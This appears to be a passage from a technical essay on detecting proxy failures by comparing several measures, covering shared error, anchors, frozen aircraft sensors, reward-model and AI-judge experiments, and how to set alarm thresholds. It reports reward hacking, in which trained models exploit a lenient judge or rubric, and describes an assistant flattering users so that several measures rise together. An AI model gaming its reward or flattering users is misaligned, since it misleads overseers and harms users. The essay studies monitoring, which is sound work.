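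The expected values in the table assume a particular split of the two measures' common variance between well-being and shared error. The scores would show that the common variance is 1.5, but not how it is split. If well-being's share were 0.5 and the shared error's were 1, a reading of 4 on measure one would mean an expected well-being of 1 instead of 2, but the second measure would still read 3 and the gap would still be 1.

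### Unequal variances

The gap stays constant in the second case partly because the two measures are equally noisy. If their own error variances were 0.9 and 0.1 instead, a plain average of 4 would still imply an expected well-being of 2.29, but the noisier measure would read 0.91 higher than the other on average, so optimization would affect the gap.

A developer may unintentionally remove that trace by making the target more accurate. The most accurate weighted average gives more weight to the less noisy measure, in this case 0.9 against 0.1. Optimizing that average until it reaches 4 improves expected well-being to 2.52, but the expected gap returns to zero, so the trigger becomes less informative about the target. Under these assumptions, this happens with any number of measures, because the weights that minimize the average's error also make it uncorrelated with every difference between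 the measures.

### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely huge. Errors with heavier tails are occasionally enormous, and an optimizer that searches for extreme scores will tend to find those cases. Whether the gap between the measures then grows depends on whether they share the enormous errors.

In a simple case, suppose again that the two measures are equally noisy, and that one action in a thousand has a large extra error. The error might add 10 to the first measure alone, as when an odd camera angle falsely raises a smile detector's reading, or 5 to both measures, as when an assistant coaxes people into smiling and clicking. Either way, the average rises by 5. The optimizer keeps every action whose average score exceeds a cut-off. These figures also come from an original calculation.

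| Actions kept | Average well-being | Gap above 3, if the error affects one measure | Gap above 3, if it affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Average score above 3 | 1.84 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Average score above 5 | 0.93 | 86% | 0.3% |

Raising the cut-off from 3 to 5 halves well-being, which is a proxy failure. The loss is the same whether the large error affects one measure or both. A disagreement trigger set at 3 would flag most of the kept actions if the error affects one measure, but would fire no more often than usual if it affects both.

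In the strong form of Goodhart's law described earlier, an extreme average most likely comes from a single enormous error, with well-being itself close to its usual level. Suppose two measures average 40. If the error affects only one of them, the scores are probably near 80 and 0, and the gap is easy to notice. If they share the error, both scores are near 40 and the gap is about its usual size.

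The scale of a measure limits how far it can err. A five-star rating that averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 cannot rise more than 2 standard deviations above its average. Minutes of use have far more room to rise, so a trigger that compares the two is more likely to catch runaway use than a runaway rating.

### What an anchor adds

An anchor is evidence about true well-being that is obtained in a different way from the measures being compared. A measure held out of training is not necessarily an anchor. For example, if a user enjoyed being flattered, a mood survey can be wrong for the same reason as a satisfaction click, even if nobody trains on the survey.

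Suppose the anchor reads A = G + η, where η is its noise. Subtracting it from the average of the measures gives

z̄ − A = c + ū − η.

Subtracting the anchor from a measure cancels true well-being and leaves the shared error, but it also leaves the anchor's noise. This noise can mislead an auditor who compares every measure with the same anchor. If the anchor reads 1 too low, every measure appears to be 1 too high, as if they shared an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent anchor noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the apparent variance of the shared error and leaves the disagreement between the measures unchanged. In the Gaussian example, an anchor with a noise variance of 0.5 would make the shared error's variance appear to be 1, twice its true value.

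An anchor that shares the measures' error misleads in the opposite direction. A company might ask a user's partner how the user is doing, but the partner may know about a quarrel with a friend only from what the user said. The shared error then cancels out of z̄ − A, and the measures wrongly pass the audit.

Afrin and Shihab address independent noise by adding a second anchor. The auditor calculates the average's error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the measures' errors, the noise drops out, leaving the true error variance. They consider this most credible when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker for mathematical answers and a separate AI judge. Well-being has no exact checker. A clinician's interview and a friend's account could serve as anchors, but both may depend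 on what the person chooses to tell them.

Anchors can also require a lot of data. When Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on overstatement for school mathematics problems, 80 pairs of answers gave a limit too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Independent noise matters less when the auditor wants an average error, because it largely cancels over many cases. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used this kind of anchor on six language models that answered opinion surveys as if they were members of the public in 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the models' average with real answers from seven of the countries to find the error for each answer option, then subtracted that error from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error in the share of people choosing an option fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.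 The disagreement between the models did not change, because the same correction applied to all six. Corrections taken from unrelated questions increased the error, which is good evidence that the real corrections had captured a shared bias.

The correction helped more when the bias was similar across countries. It reduced the error by 12.3 points in the third of questions where the bias varied least between countries, but by only 1.9 points in the third where it varied most. A company that anchors its measures on volunteers in one country would need to check some users in other countries before relying on the same correction there.

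### Two frozen sensors

The redesigned 737 MAX software compares two sensors, so it would not react if both stuck at the same wrong angle. Something similar happened in November 2008, when an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the crew lost control while checking the automatic stall protections.

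The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report, water had entered two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and the water froze during the flight. Both sensors stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising. They stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly identical values, and the monitoring system gave no warning, according to the BEA findings that Albright (2016) reproduces.

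The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protections to activate. The true angle rose, but the two frozen sensors did not move, so the protections never came on. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning 62 seconds before the recording ended. The crew's actions contributed to the crash along with the ice. They had improvised the test far below the 14,000 feet that Airbus specified, and they did not correct a stabilizer that had moved fully nose-up.

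The German BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) on a similar incident, involving an Airbus A321 in 2014, explains how two frozen sensors can cause flight control computers to reject a working one. The computers compared each sensor with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed too much from it. They used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as they accepted both. If two sensors are stuck at x and the third correctly reads y, the mean is (2x + y)/3. The working sensor is then always twice as far from the mean as the frozen ones, so the computers reject it first. The A320 belongs to the same family of aircraft, so its computers probably treated the working sensor the same way in 2008.

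In the 2014 incident, the frozen sensors wrongly triggered the protections. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped the descent, during which the computers rejected sensor 3. A failure message then identified sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its readings. The crew did so, but it had no effect. The technicians later looked at all three readings and suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, the aircraft responded normally again, and it landed safely. A company could make the same mistake by dismissing a worse later report as the outlier because clicks, smiles and mood surveys had all improved.

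In 2008, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. Ice could distort only the first estimate, so the two diverged and a cockpit message prompted the crew to check the weight. According to the BEA findings in Albright, nobody noticed the message.

A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required this family of aircraft to have new software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. According to an anonymous reply to Rocket3837 (2023) on a pilots' forum, the software checks each sensor against the load factor, the ratio of the aircraft's lift to its weight. Lift depends on the angle of attack, so the check can detect a frozen sensor even when a second one has frozen at the same angle.

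## How well disagreement has detected failing measures in experiments

Disagreement can reveal errors specific to one measure but not errors the measures share, so its value as a signal to ask a human, fall back or stop depends on how much error real measures share. The experiments below estimate this using AI models as the measures. The models predict survey answers, solve problems or score other models' work, and researchers can check them against real survey results, an answer key or a stronger model. Well-being measures such as smiles and satisfaction clicks are much harder to check.

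### Predicting which estimates are wrong

The most direct test is Zerhoudi's survey experiment, described earlier, in which six language models from four families answered 60 opinion questions in place of the public in 12 countries. Averaging the models' answers gave estimates of each level (the share of people in a country who choose a particular answer) and of the difference in level between any two countries.

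Zerhoudi classed an estimate as valid if it was clearly within 10 percentage points of the figure from real respondents, invalid if it was clearly further away, and unresolved if sampling error made either verdict possible. Zerhoudi measured disagreement as the average distance of the six models' estimates from their mean.

Zerhoudi summarized the results with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen invalid estimate has larger disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

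The AUC was 0.87 for differences between countries and 0.71 for levels. It was higher for differences because the models shared 58% of their error variance, and about two-thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when countries were compared. For example, if all six models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, the models still agree although both levels are wrong, but the difference between the countries is right.

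The same cancellation helps a trigger that compares a new assistant with the current one, unless the new version itself causes the error, for example by starting to flatter users.

Zerhoudi then simulated sending the most disputed fifth of the differences to humans. Among the remaining differences with a clear verdict, the invalid share fell from 63.7% to 54.8%. The table below covers all 14,388 differences, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

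| Verdict | All differences | The four-fifths kept | The fifth sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20% | 24% | Under 5% |
| Invalid | 32% | 25% | About 60% |
| Unresolved | 48% | 51% | About 36% |

Very few of these alarms were false, but they caught only about two in five of the invalid differences. Invalid estimates were common in this experiment, so random alarms would often have been right too.

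Some of Zerhoudi's checks gave weaker results. The test for validity allowed for random variation in the models' answers, which also affects disagreement. When Zerhoudi removed this allowance, the AUC fell to 0.78 for differences and 0.63 for levels. When the analysis kept only the answer the models chose most often for each question, the figures were 0.61 and 0.35. An AUC of 0.35 means the invalid levels tended to have less disagreement than the valid ones.

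Questions with ordered answers matter most for well-being because life-satisfaction scales are of this type. On these questions, disagreement predicted invalid differences in the average answer with an AUC of 0.72, but it predicted invalid averages no better than chance (AUC 0.51).

### Unanimous and wrong

When a question has one right answer, researchers can count the cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave seven sets of problems to four language models from different developers. Each model answered every problem alone, and the most common answer was taken as the panel's.

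Suppose a trigger had fired whenever at least one model dissented. Liu's published rates imply roughly these counts for three of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Panel wrong, trigger fires | Panel wrong, no alarm | Panel right, trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) | 20 | 2 | 55 |
| GPQA (198 graduate science questions) | 119 | 6 | 53 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 general-knowledge questions) | 399 | 143 | 121 |

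The trigger would have missed 5% of the panel's wrong answers on GPQA and 26% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure is low partly because the four models rarely agreed. They were unanimous on only about 26 questions and wrong on six of them, so their unanimous answers were right 77% of the time, compared with 99.5% on MATH-500. The same degree of agreement can therefore justify very different confidence in different subjects.

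Liu attributes the high number of misses on MMLU-Pro to its format. Models that don't know the answer must still pick from ten options, so they often pick the same wrong one. A click on "satisfied" or "not satisfied" has only two options, which makes accidental agreement even more likely.

Liu examined each of the six GPQA cases. In two, the panel was right and the automatic grader had failed to recognize the answer because of its format. The other four came from tendencies the models shared. In one, all four models gave a compound's heat of formation per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, they all arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536 because they made the same assumption about how a particle accelerator works, whereas independent arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers.

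Liu also derived a formula for the probability that a panel is unanimous and wrong:

(Σⱼ sⱼᴹ) × E[(1 − p)ᴹ].

M is the number of models, and p is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, which varies by question. E[(1 − p)ᴹ] is the average probability that all M models are wrong. The term sⱼ is the share of wrong answers that go to the jth most popular wrong answer, so the first factor is the probability that the models all make the same mistake when they are all wrong. The formula predicted 3.0% for GPQA, which matched the observed rate, and 15.5% for MMLU-Pro, where the observed rate was 14.3%.

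Adding models makes both factors smaller, but it may not help with the worst questions. If every model always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten, a panel of any size will be unanimous and wrong at least 10% of the time. Estimating the formula's inputs also takes a few hundred questions with known answers, so a company could not use it for well-being measures without first finding an anchor.

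### How many independent judges a panel contains

Liu found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models under the formula for the effective number of measures.

Afrin and Shihab found a similar figure, about 1.5, for four reward models. In their audit, two small language models each wrote 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts, and the audit selected the answer with the highest average score from a panel of reward models. Going from one reward model to four cut the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but the selected answer's shortfall from the best available answer shrank by only 10% and 16%.

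Afrin and Shihab judged quality in this audit with a separate reward model that they had kept out of every panel. As with any imperfect anchor, random noise in that model would make the estimate of 1.5 too low, and mistakes it shares with the panel would make the estimate too high.

Their second audit used school mathematics problems with an answer key. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, and the table shows how often each rule chose a correct answer.

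| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Highest plain average | 12 |
| Highest average after a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Highest minimum score | 13 |
| Average weighted by how the models' errors vary together | 13 |
| CARE, a method that models causes of shared error | 11 |
| The single model that did best on earlier problems | 9 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain average. Penalizing disagreement, the closest of these rules to a trigger, led to one more correct answer across 120 problems. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

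### Training against one judge

Unlike the work on Liu's panel and the survey simulators, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in training. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. One AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the training rewarded answers that met more of them. A panel of three stronger models from different developers applied the same rubrics as a held-out measure, which had no part in the training.

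The result depended on the quality of the training judge. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in both subjects.

At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

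| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training score ended training at or near its peak, while the panel's score had peaked midway. A developer with only the training score would have seen no reason to stop. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, supports the panel's result. It peaked after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

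With the stronger judge, the training score and the panel's score stayed close together, so a trigger that compared them probably would not have fired, even though the answers still had a problem. When comparing medical answers using the rubrics, the three panel members preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of the questions, but without rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4%.

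The rubrics probably explain much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated its answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

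In this case, asking the same judges a broader question exposed the failure, which replacing the judges would not have done. A company could make a similar mistake by collecting five measures of whether users enjoyed a conversation and none of how their lives were going.

The experiment's main limitations are that Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and used a panel of AI models. In a separate check, though, the panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

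### Earlier work on reward-model ensembles

Before these panels, researchers mostly studied ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained for the same task. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reported an early, discouraging result from ensembles that scored summaries. Every member started from the same pretrained model, a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text. The members differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in which human comparisons they learned from.

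Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which pairs of summaries humans should label, an approach similar to the one in *Query by Committee*. After 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members. With 42 members it was still only 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model.

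A later test of using disagreement to choose which prompts to label was inconclusive. Afrin and Shihab trained a small model on prompts that divided their judges and compared it with a model trained on random prompts. Across three repetitions, the model trained on disputed prompts scored an average of 0.023 higher with a held-out judge (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.069).

Disagreement looked more useful as a penalty in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers, and five smaller reward models learned from the labels. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate inconsistent human raters.

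With these noisy labels, picking the answer with the highest average score from thousands of candidates eventually made the gold score worse. Using the lowest of the five scores prevented this decline, as did subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. In reinforcement learning, where the system trains on the score instead of picking from a list, both rules prevented the decline only when combined with a small penalty for straying too far from the original model.

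In the same experiment, disagreement among the reward models grew during training. When the system trained on the average score, the variance among the models almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%.

In the earlier calculation with normal errors, optimizing the average of two equally noisy measures left the gap unchanged. Disagreement probably increased here because training led to unfamiliar answers, where the reward models' errors grew larger and less alike. Coste and colleagues did not set a threshold and count alarms, but disagreement this large should have been easy to notice.

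Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers later looked for methods that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced the ensemble with one reward model that had three separate output layers. This also reduced the decline in the gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensemble members were too similar. They repeated the pretraining five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. On ordinary examples, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate.

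Differences between the reward models appeared under optimization. When one reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, the others gave its picks lower scores than it did. The gap was larger for reward models from a different pretraining run, while those from the same run shared more of its errors. Reinforcement learning on one reward model also made the reward models agree less about how to rank answers.

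The more diverse ensembles chose better answers. In one summarization test, an evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the original system 90% of the time when the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs. The figure was 87.3% when they came from the same run and 85.3% when a single reward model chose the summary.

But errors shared by all the reward models in the ensemble remained. About 8% of the human-rated examples of helpful answers were lists, compared with about 50% of answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all gave higher scores for these changes, so comparing their scores would have given no warning.

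### Why the results differ

| Study | What the system optimized | How the measures differed | What served as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi | Nothing | Four model families | Real survey answers |
| Liu | Nothing, in the unanimity test | Four developers | Answer keys |
| Afrin and Shihab | Mostly the panel's combined score | Three model families | A held-out reward model or an answer key |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | One judge | A judge and three stronger models | The three stronger models |
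| Gleave and Irving | Nothing, in the test against error | One pretrained model | A model trained on all the human labels |
| Coste and colleagues | One reward model or a combined score | One pretrained model | The model that wrote the labels |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | One reward model or a combined score | One or five pretraining runs | Larger models |

Disagreement gave the clearest warning when the system optimized one flawed measure and the others weren't used in the optimization. This happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge and with the single reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* paper. Results were mixed when the system optimized a combined score. Disagreement rose sharply in Coste and colleagues' experiment, but the models in the *Helping or Herding?* ensembles gave consistently high scores to lists and long summaries.

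The source of the labels may explain part of that contrast. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from the gold model, which also served as the truth. Some labels were reversed, but at random, so the reward models had no consistent human bias to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their tasks. In the summarization data, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Well-being measures are more like the second case, because people's answers and clicks can also be consistently biased.

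More diverse measures usually help, but disagreement between them doesn't always detect errors better. Liu compared panels of different models with panels of repeated answers from one model on 30 competition mathematics problems. The diverse panels were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate, but agreement predicted correctness better in the single-model panels, with an AUC 0.10 to 0.13 higher.

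Zerhoudi found the opposite with surveys. For five of the six models, variation between a model's own repeated answers predicted invalid differences with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between models had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. This may be because a hard mathematics problem makes a model's answers inconsistent, while a model with a fixed view of a country can repeat the same biased answer every time.

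The result of a test can also depend on which measure is treated as the truth. Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their systems with a large reward model that had learned from the same data as the ensembles. When they used a different language model that had not seen that data, they found more cases where further training made the output worse. In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, two held-out judges ranked mathematics answers somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation was −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Those prompts had no answer key, so an auditor could reach different conclusions depending on which judge they treated as correct.

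### From model judges to people

None of these experiments compared measures of human well-being, so their results don't show how well disagreement would detect failures in clicks, smiles and surveys. A smile detector and a life-satisfaction survey differ more in how they work than two language models do, so they may make fewer of the same errors. But a flattering conversation can raise clicks, smiles and same-day survey scores together. Well-being measures also track different things, such as mood and meaning, whereas the judges in these experiments were mostly trying to measure the same thing, so disagreement between well-being measures would produce more false alarms.

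The design lessons depend less on the exact numbers. Comparing changes in the measures removes errors that stay constant, and this made disagreement more informative in Zerhoudi's surveys. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support keeping a good measure out of training and asking at least one broader question. *Helping or Herding?* suggests choosing measures with different origins, because measures with a common origin tended to make the same mistakes.

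Zerhoudi also tested a case closer to human behaviour, using conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The language models simulated the people who received the appeal, and Zerhoudi compared the results with the recorded donation decisions. The models all overstated people's engagement by such similar amounts that Zerhoudi could not calculate how well disagreement predicted error. If quick measures of an assistant's benefits were all too optimistic in the same way, a trigger based on disagreement between them would not fire.

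A direct test could borrow the design of the survey experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and record their clicks, expressions and answers to short surveys. Months later, they would assess the same people with a method that doesn't rely on any of those measures, such as interviews with clinicians who don't know which version each person used. The AUC would be the probability that a version that left people worse off had shown a larger early gap between measures than one that didn't. With only two or three versions, this estimate would be very imprecise, so the trial would need many versions, or enough people to compare individuals' gaps instead.

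## Setting the threshold

An AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working trigger needs a single threshold, and *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* leaves open how to choose it. The right threshold depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm a missed failure does and how common failures are.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a decision is a proxy failure, given everything the company knows about it. A review costs c, counting the reviewer's time and any delay. An uncorrected failure does harm L, and a review corrects a failure with probability h. Reviewing the decision prevents phL of harm on average, so the company should review when phL is greater than c, or

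p > c/(hL).

If c is 1, L is 100 and h is 0.8, the cut-off is 1/80, or 1.25%. The company should then review even decisions that are almost 99% likely to be sound. If c is 10, perhaps because only specialists can do the reviews, the cut-off rises to 12.5%.

Nobody can put an exact dollar value on a lost friendship, but the rule requires only the ratio of L to c. A company that sets L at 100 times c is willing to pay for up to 100 reviews to correct one failure. It can choose a different ratio for each kind of decision. The cut-off should be lower for advice about leaving a partner than for advice about a film. Ending a training run needs a separate threshold because it costs much more than checking a reply.

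The rule leaves out any harm that reviews do. Suppose reviewers wrongly block 5% of the sound decisions they see, with a loss of 20 each. That adds 1 to the average loss from reviewing a sound decision, and the cut-off rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%. Halving h instead, which could happen if reviewers are overloaded, would also raise the cut-off to 2.5%.

### From a probability to a gap

A trigger measures a gap, so the company has to convert the cut-off from a probability. Bayes' rule connects the two:

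p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) × LR(d).

Here π is the base rate, the share of all decisions that are failures. LR(d) is the likelihood ratio, the frequency of a gap of size d among failures divided by its frequency among sound decisions. With a base rate of 1%, a cut-off of 1.25% requires a likelihood ratio of about 1.25, so the gap only has to be slightly more common among failures than among sound decisions. A cut-off of 12.5% requires a ratio of about 14.

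The company then needs to know how gaps are distributed in both groups. In the following invented example, the gap is the change in satisfaction at the time minus the change in a later report, so a positive gap means that people liked the decision more at first than they did afterwards. Among sound decisions the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among failures the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is the same. The likelihood ratio is then

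LR(d) = exp(2.5d − 3.125),

which reaches 1.25 at a gap of 1.34 and 14 at a gap of 2.31. These are the two thresholds.

Both depend on the base rate, which the company may know only roughly. For the cheaper reviews, the threshold would be 2.26 if one decision in 1,000 were a failure and 0.68 if one in 20 were. In the second case, an average decision is risky enough to justify a review, so the gap mainly helps to identify the decisions that can safely go without one.

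### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 decisions are failures, and its trigger flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the sound decisions. Reviewers then receive 80 failures and 495 sound decisions, so only 14% of the 575 alarms are correct. Reviewers who expected the alarm to be 95% accurate may conclude that it is broken, but the proportion is low because sound decisions outnumber failures by 99 to 1.

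In the normal example, a threshold of 1.645 gives these rates. The table compares it with the two thresholds from the cost rule. Net benefit is the harm prevented minus the cost of the reviews.

| Threshold | Sent to review | Failures caught | Failures missed | Net benefit if c = 1 | Net benefit if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 980 | 88 | 12 | 6,060 | −2,760 |
| 1.645 | 575 | 80 | 20 | 5,825 | 650 |
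| 2.31 | 161 | 58 | 42 | 4,479 | 3,030 |

A threshold that raises more than ten alarms for every failure caught is worth using when each review has a cost of 1, but it does more harm than having no trigger when each review has a cost of 10.

The threshold in the middle row, a gap of 1.645, is too low for expensive reviews. A decision with exactly that gap has only a 2.6% chance of being a failure, well below the 12.5% cut-off, so reviewing it at a cost of 10 wastes money. The average chance of failure among all flagged decisions is 14%, which is above the cut-off, because some of them have very large gaps. A company that wants to know whether its threshold is too low should therefore look at what reviewers find in the cases just above it.

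### Checking every day

The false-alarm rate also depends on how often the company checks. If a sound assistant has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78%. To keep the 30-day chance at about 5%, the company could divide the 5% by 30 and allow a 0.17% chance each day. It would then have to fix the end date in advance, and the daily threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9 standard deviations.

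A sequential test avoids the fixed end date by accumulating evidence. Suppose a sound assistant's average gap exceeds some level on 5% of days, and the company wants to detect a version that exceeds it on 20% of days. It starts a running score at 1. After a day above the level it multiplies the score by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and after any other day by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. For a sound assistant the average multiplier is

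0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1,

so the score has no upward tendency. A result called Ville's inequality, which *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes as the formal guarantee behind this kind of monitoring, limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 1/α to at most α. If the alarm sounds at a score of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the company keeps watching. Two high days at the start bring the score only to 16, but a third brings it to 64.

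The drawback is that the alarm takes roughly three to four weeks to sound if the assistant begins to exceed the level on 20% of days. The delay is longer if the change comes late, because the score drifts down on ordinary days. After 100 ordinary days it has typically shrunk to about a ten-thousandth, and the same change then takes about three months to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a remedy in which a separate test starts every day and the alarm sounds when any of them fires. This method eventually produces false alarms, so designers weigh the average time until one against the average delay in detecting a real change.

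Small, harmless changes don't have to set off these tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a rule in which the company calculates an upper bound on the original average loss and a lower bound on the current average loss. The alarm sounds only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

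In practice the guarantee has a mixed record. *E-valuator* (2025) applied a sequential test to scores that rate an AI agent's work in progress. The test kept false alarms at or below the chosen rate on every dataset, while thresholds on the raw scores sometimes exceeded it. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reported that, on real streams of forecasts, detectors meant to make false alarms rare fired in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The guarantee assumes that a sound system's chance of a high reading stays within its limit whatever happened before, and real data often break that assumption. Satisfaction may dip every weekend, for example, or stay low throughout a holiday. The same paper recommends counting how often the installed monitor fires on data known to be clean. It also found that the harm came from the automatic response to the alarms, which is a reason to choose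 responses that do little harm when the alarm is wrong.

### Budgets, error targets and calibration

A company that can't estimate L or the base rate can choose a threshold in other ways. The simplest is a fixed review budget. The company works out how many decisions it can review, then reviews those with the largest gaps. Zerhoudi did this in simulation with the most disputed fifth of the survey comparisons.

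A budget still implies a cost per review. If the company in the example can review only 200 of its 10,000 decisions, the threshold is about 2.2 and the reviews catch 62 failures. The last decision reviewed has a 9.8% chance of being a failure, so stopping there makes sense only if a review costs about 7.8. If reviews really cost 1, the company should hire more reviewers. A budget also hides general deterioration. If a new version doubles every gap, the number of alarms stays at 200, so the company should record the threshold that the budget produces each week.

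In selective prediction, the system handles a decision itself when the gap is below a threshold and otherwise passes it on. Coverage is the share of decisions it handles itself, and risk is the failure rate among them. In the example, a threshold of 1.645 gives a coverage of 94% and a risk of 0.21%. Lowering it to 1.34 reduces coverage to 90% and risk to 0.13%. The company decides how much risk it will accept, then picks the threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit.

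Shared error limits how far the risk can fall. Suppose that a fifth of the failures come from errors that all the measures share, so the gaps between the measures look the same as they do for sound decisions. Lowering the threshold then removes these failures no faster than it removes sound decisions, and the risk can't fall below about 0.2%. The company also needs an anchor to measure the risk. Even if it checked 1,500 unreviewed decisions and found no failures, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 0.2%.

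Conformal calibration controls the false-alarm rate without assuming that gaps follow a normal distribution. The company collects, say, 199 decisions it knows to be sound, ranks them by gap, and sets the threshold at the 190th smallest gap. If the next sound decision comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

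*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee holds for any score, although the choice of score affects how informative the result is. A useless measure of disagreement would therefore still produce false alarms 5% of the time, but it would catch only about 5% of failures.

Calibration matters especially when some of the measures are learned models, because the raw size of their disagreement can be arbitrary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses simple ensembles that fit their training data exactly. Doubling the spread of the models' random starting values, which the designer chooses, quadruples the variance of their predictions, so a threshold set for one ensemble may be meaningless for another. *UNIQ* (2026) handles differences in scale between tasks by dividing the disagreement by a calibrated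 error level, so the cut-off is 1 on every task.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits missed failures. The company labels 999 decisions as sound or failed and adds one imaginary missed failure as a precaution. To keep missed failures to 0.5% of all decisions, it chooses the highest threshold that misses no more than four real failures, since (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.5%. This works because lowering the threshold can never increase the number of missed failures.

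The failure rate among decisions that skip review is harder to control, because lowering the threshold can raise it if the extra reviews remove only sound decisions. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to losses of this kind. They tested it by removing low-confidence claims from a language model's medical answers, and the share of false claims among the rest stayed at or below every target they tried. They note that such guarantees hold on average over many cases. A trigger that misfires 5% of the time overall may misfire much more often for some people.

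### Separate thresholds

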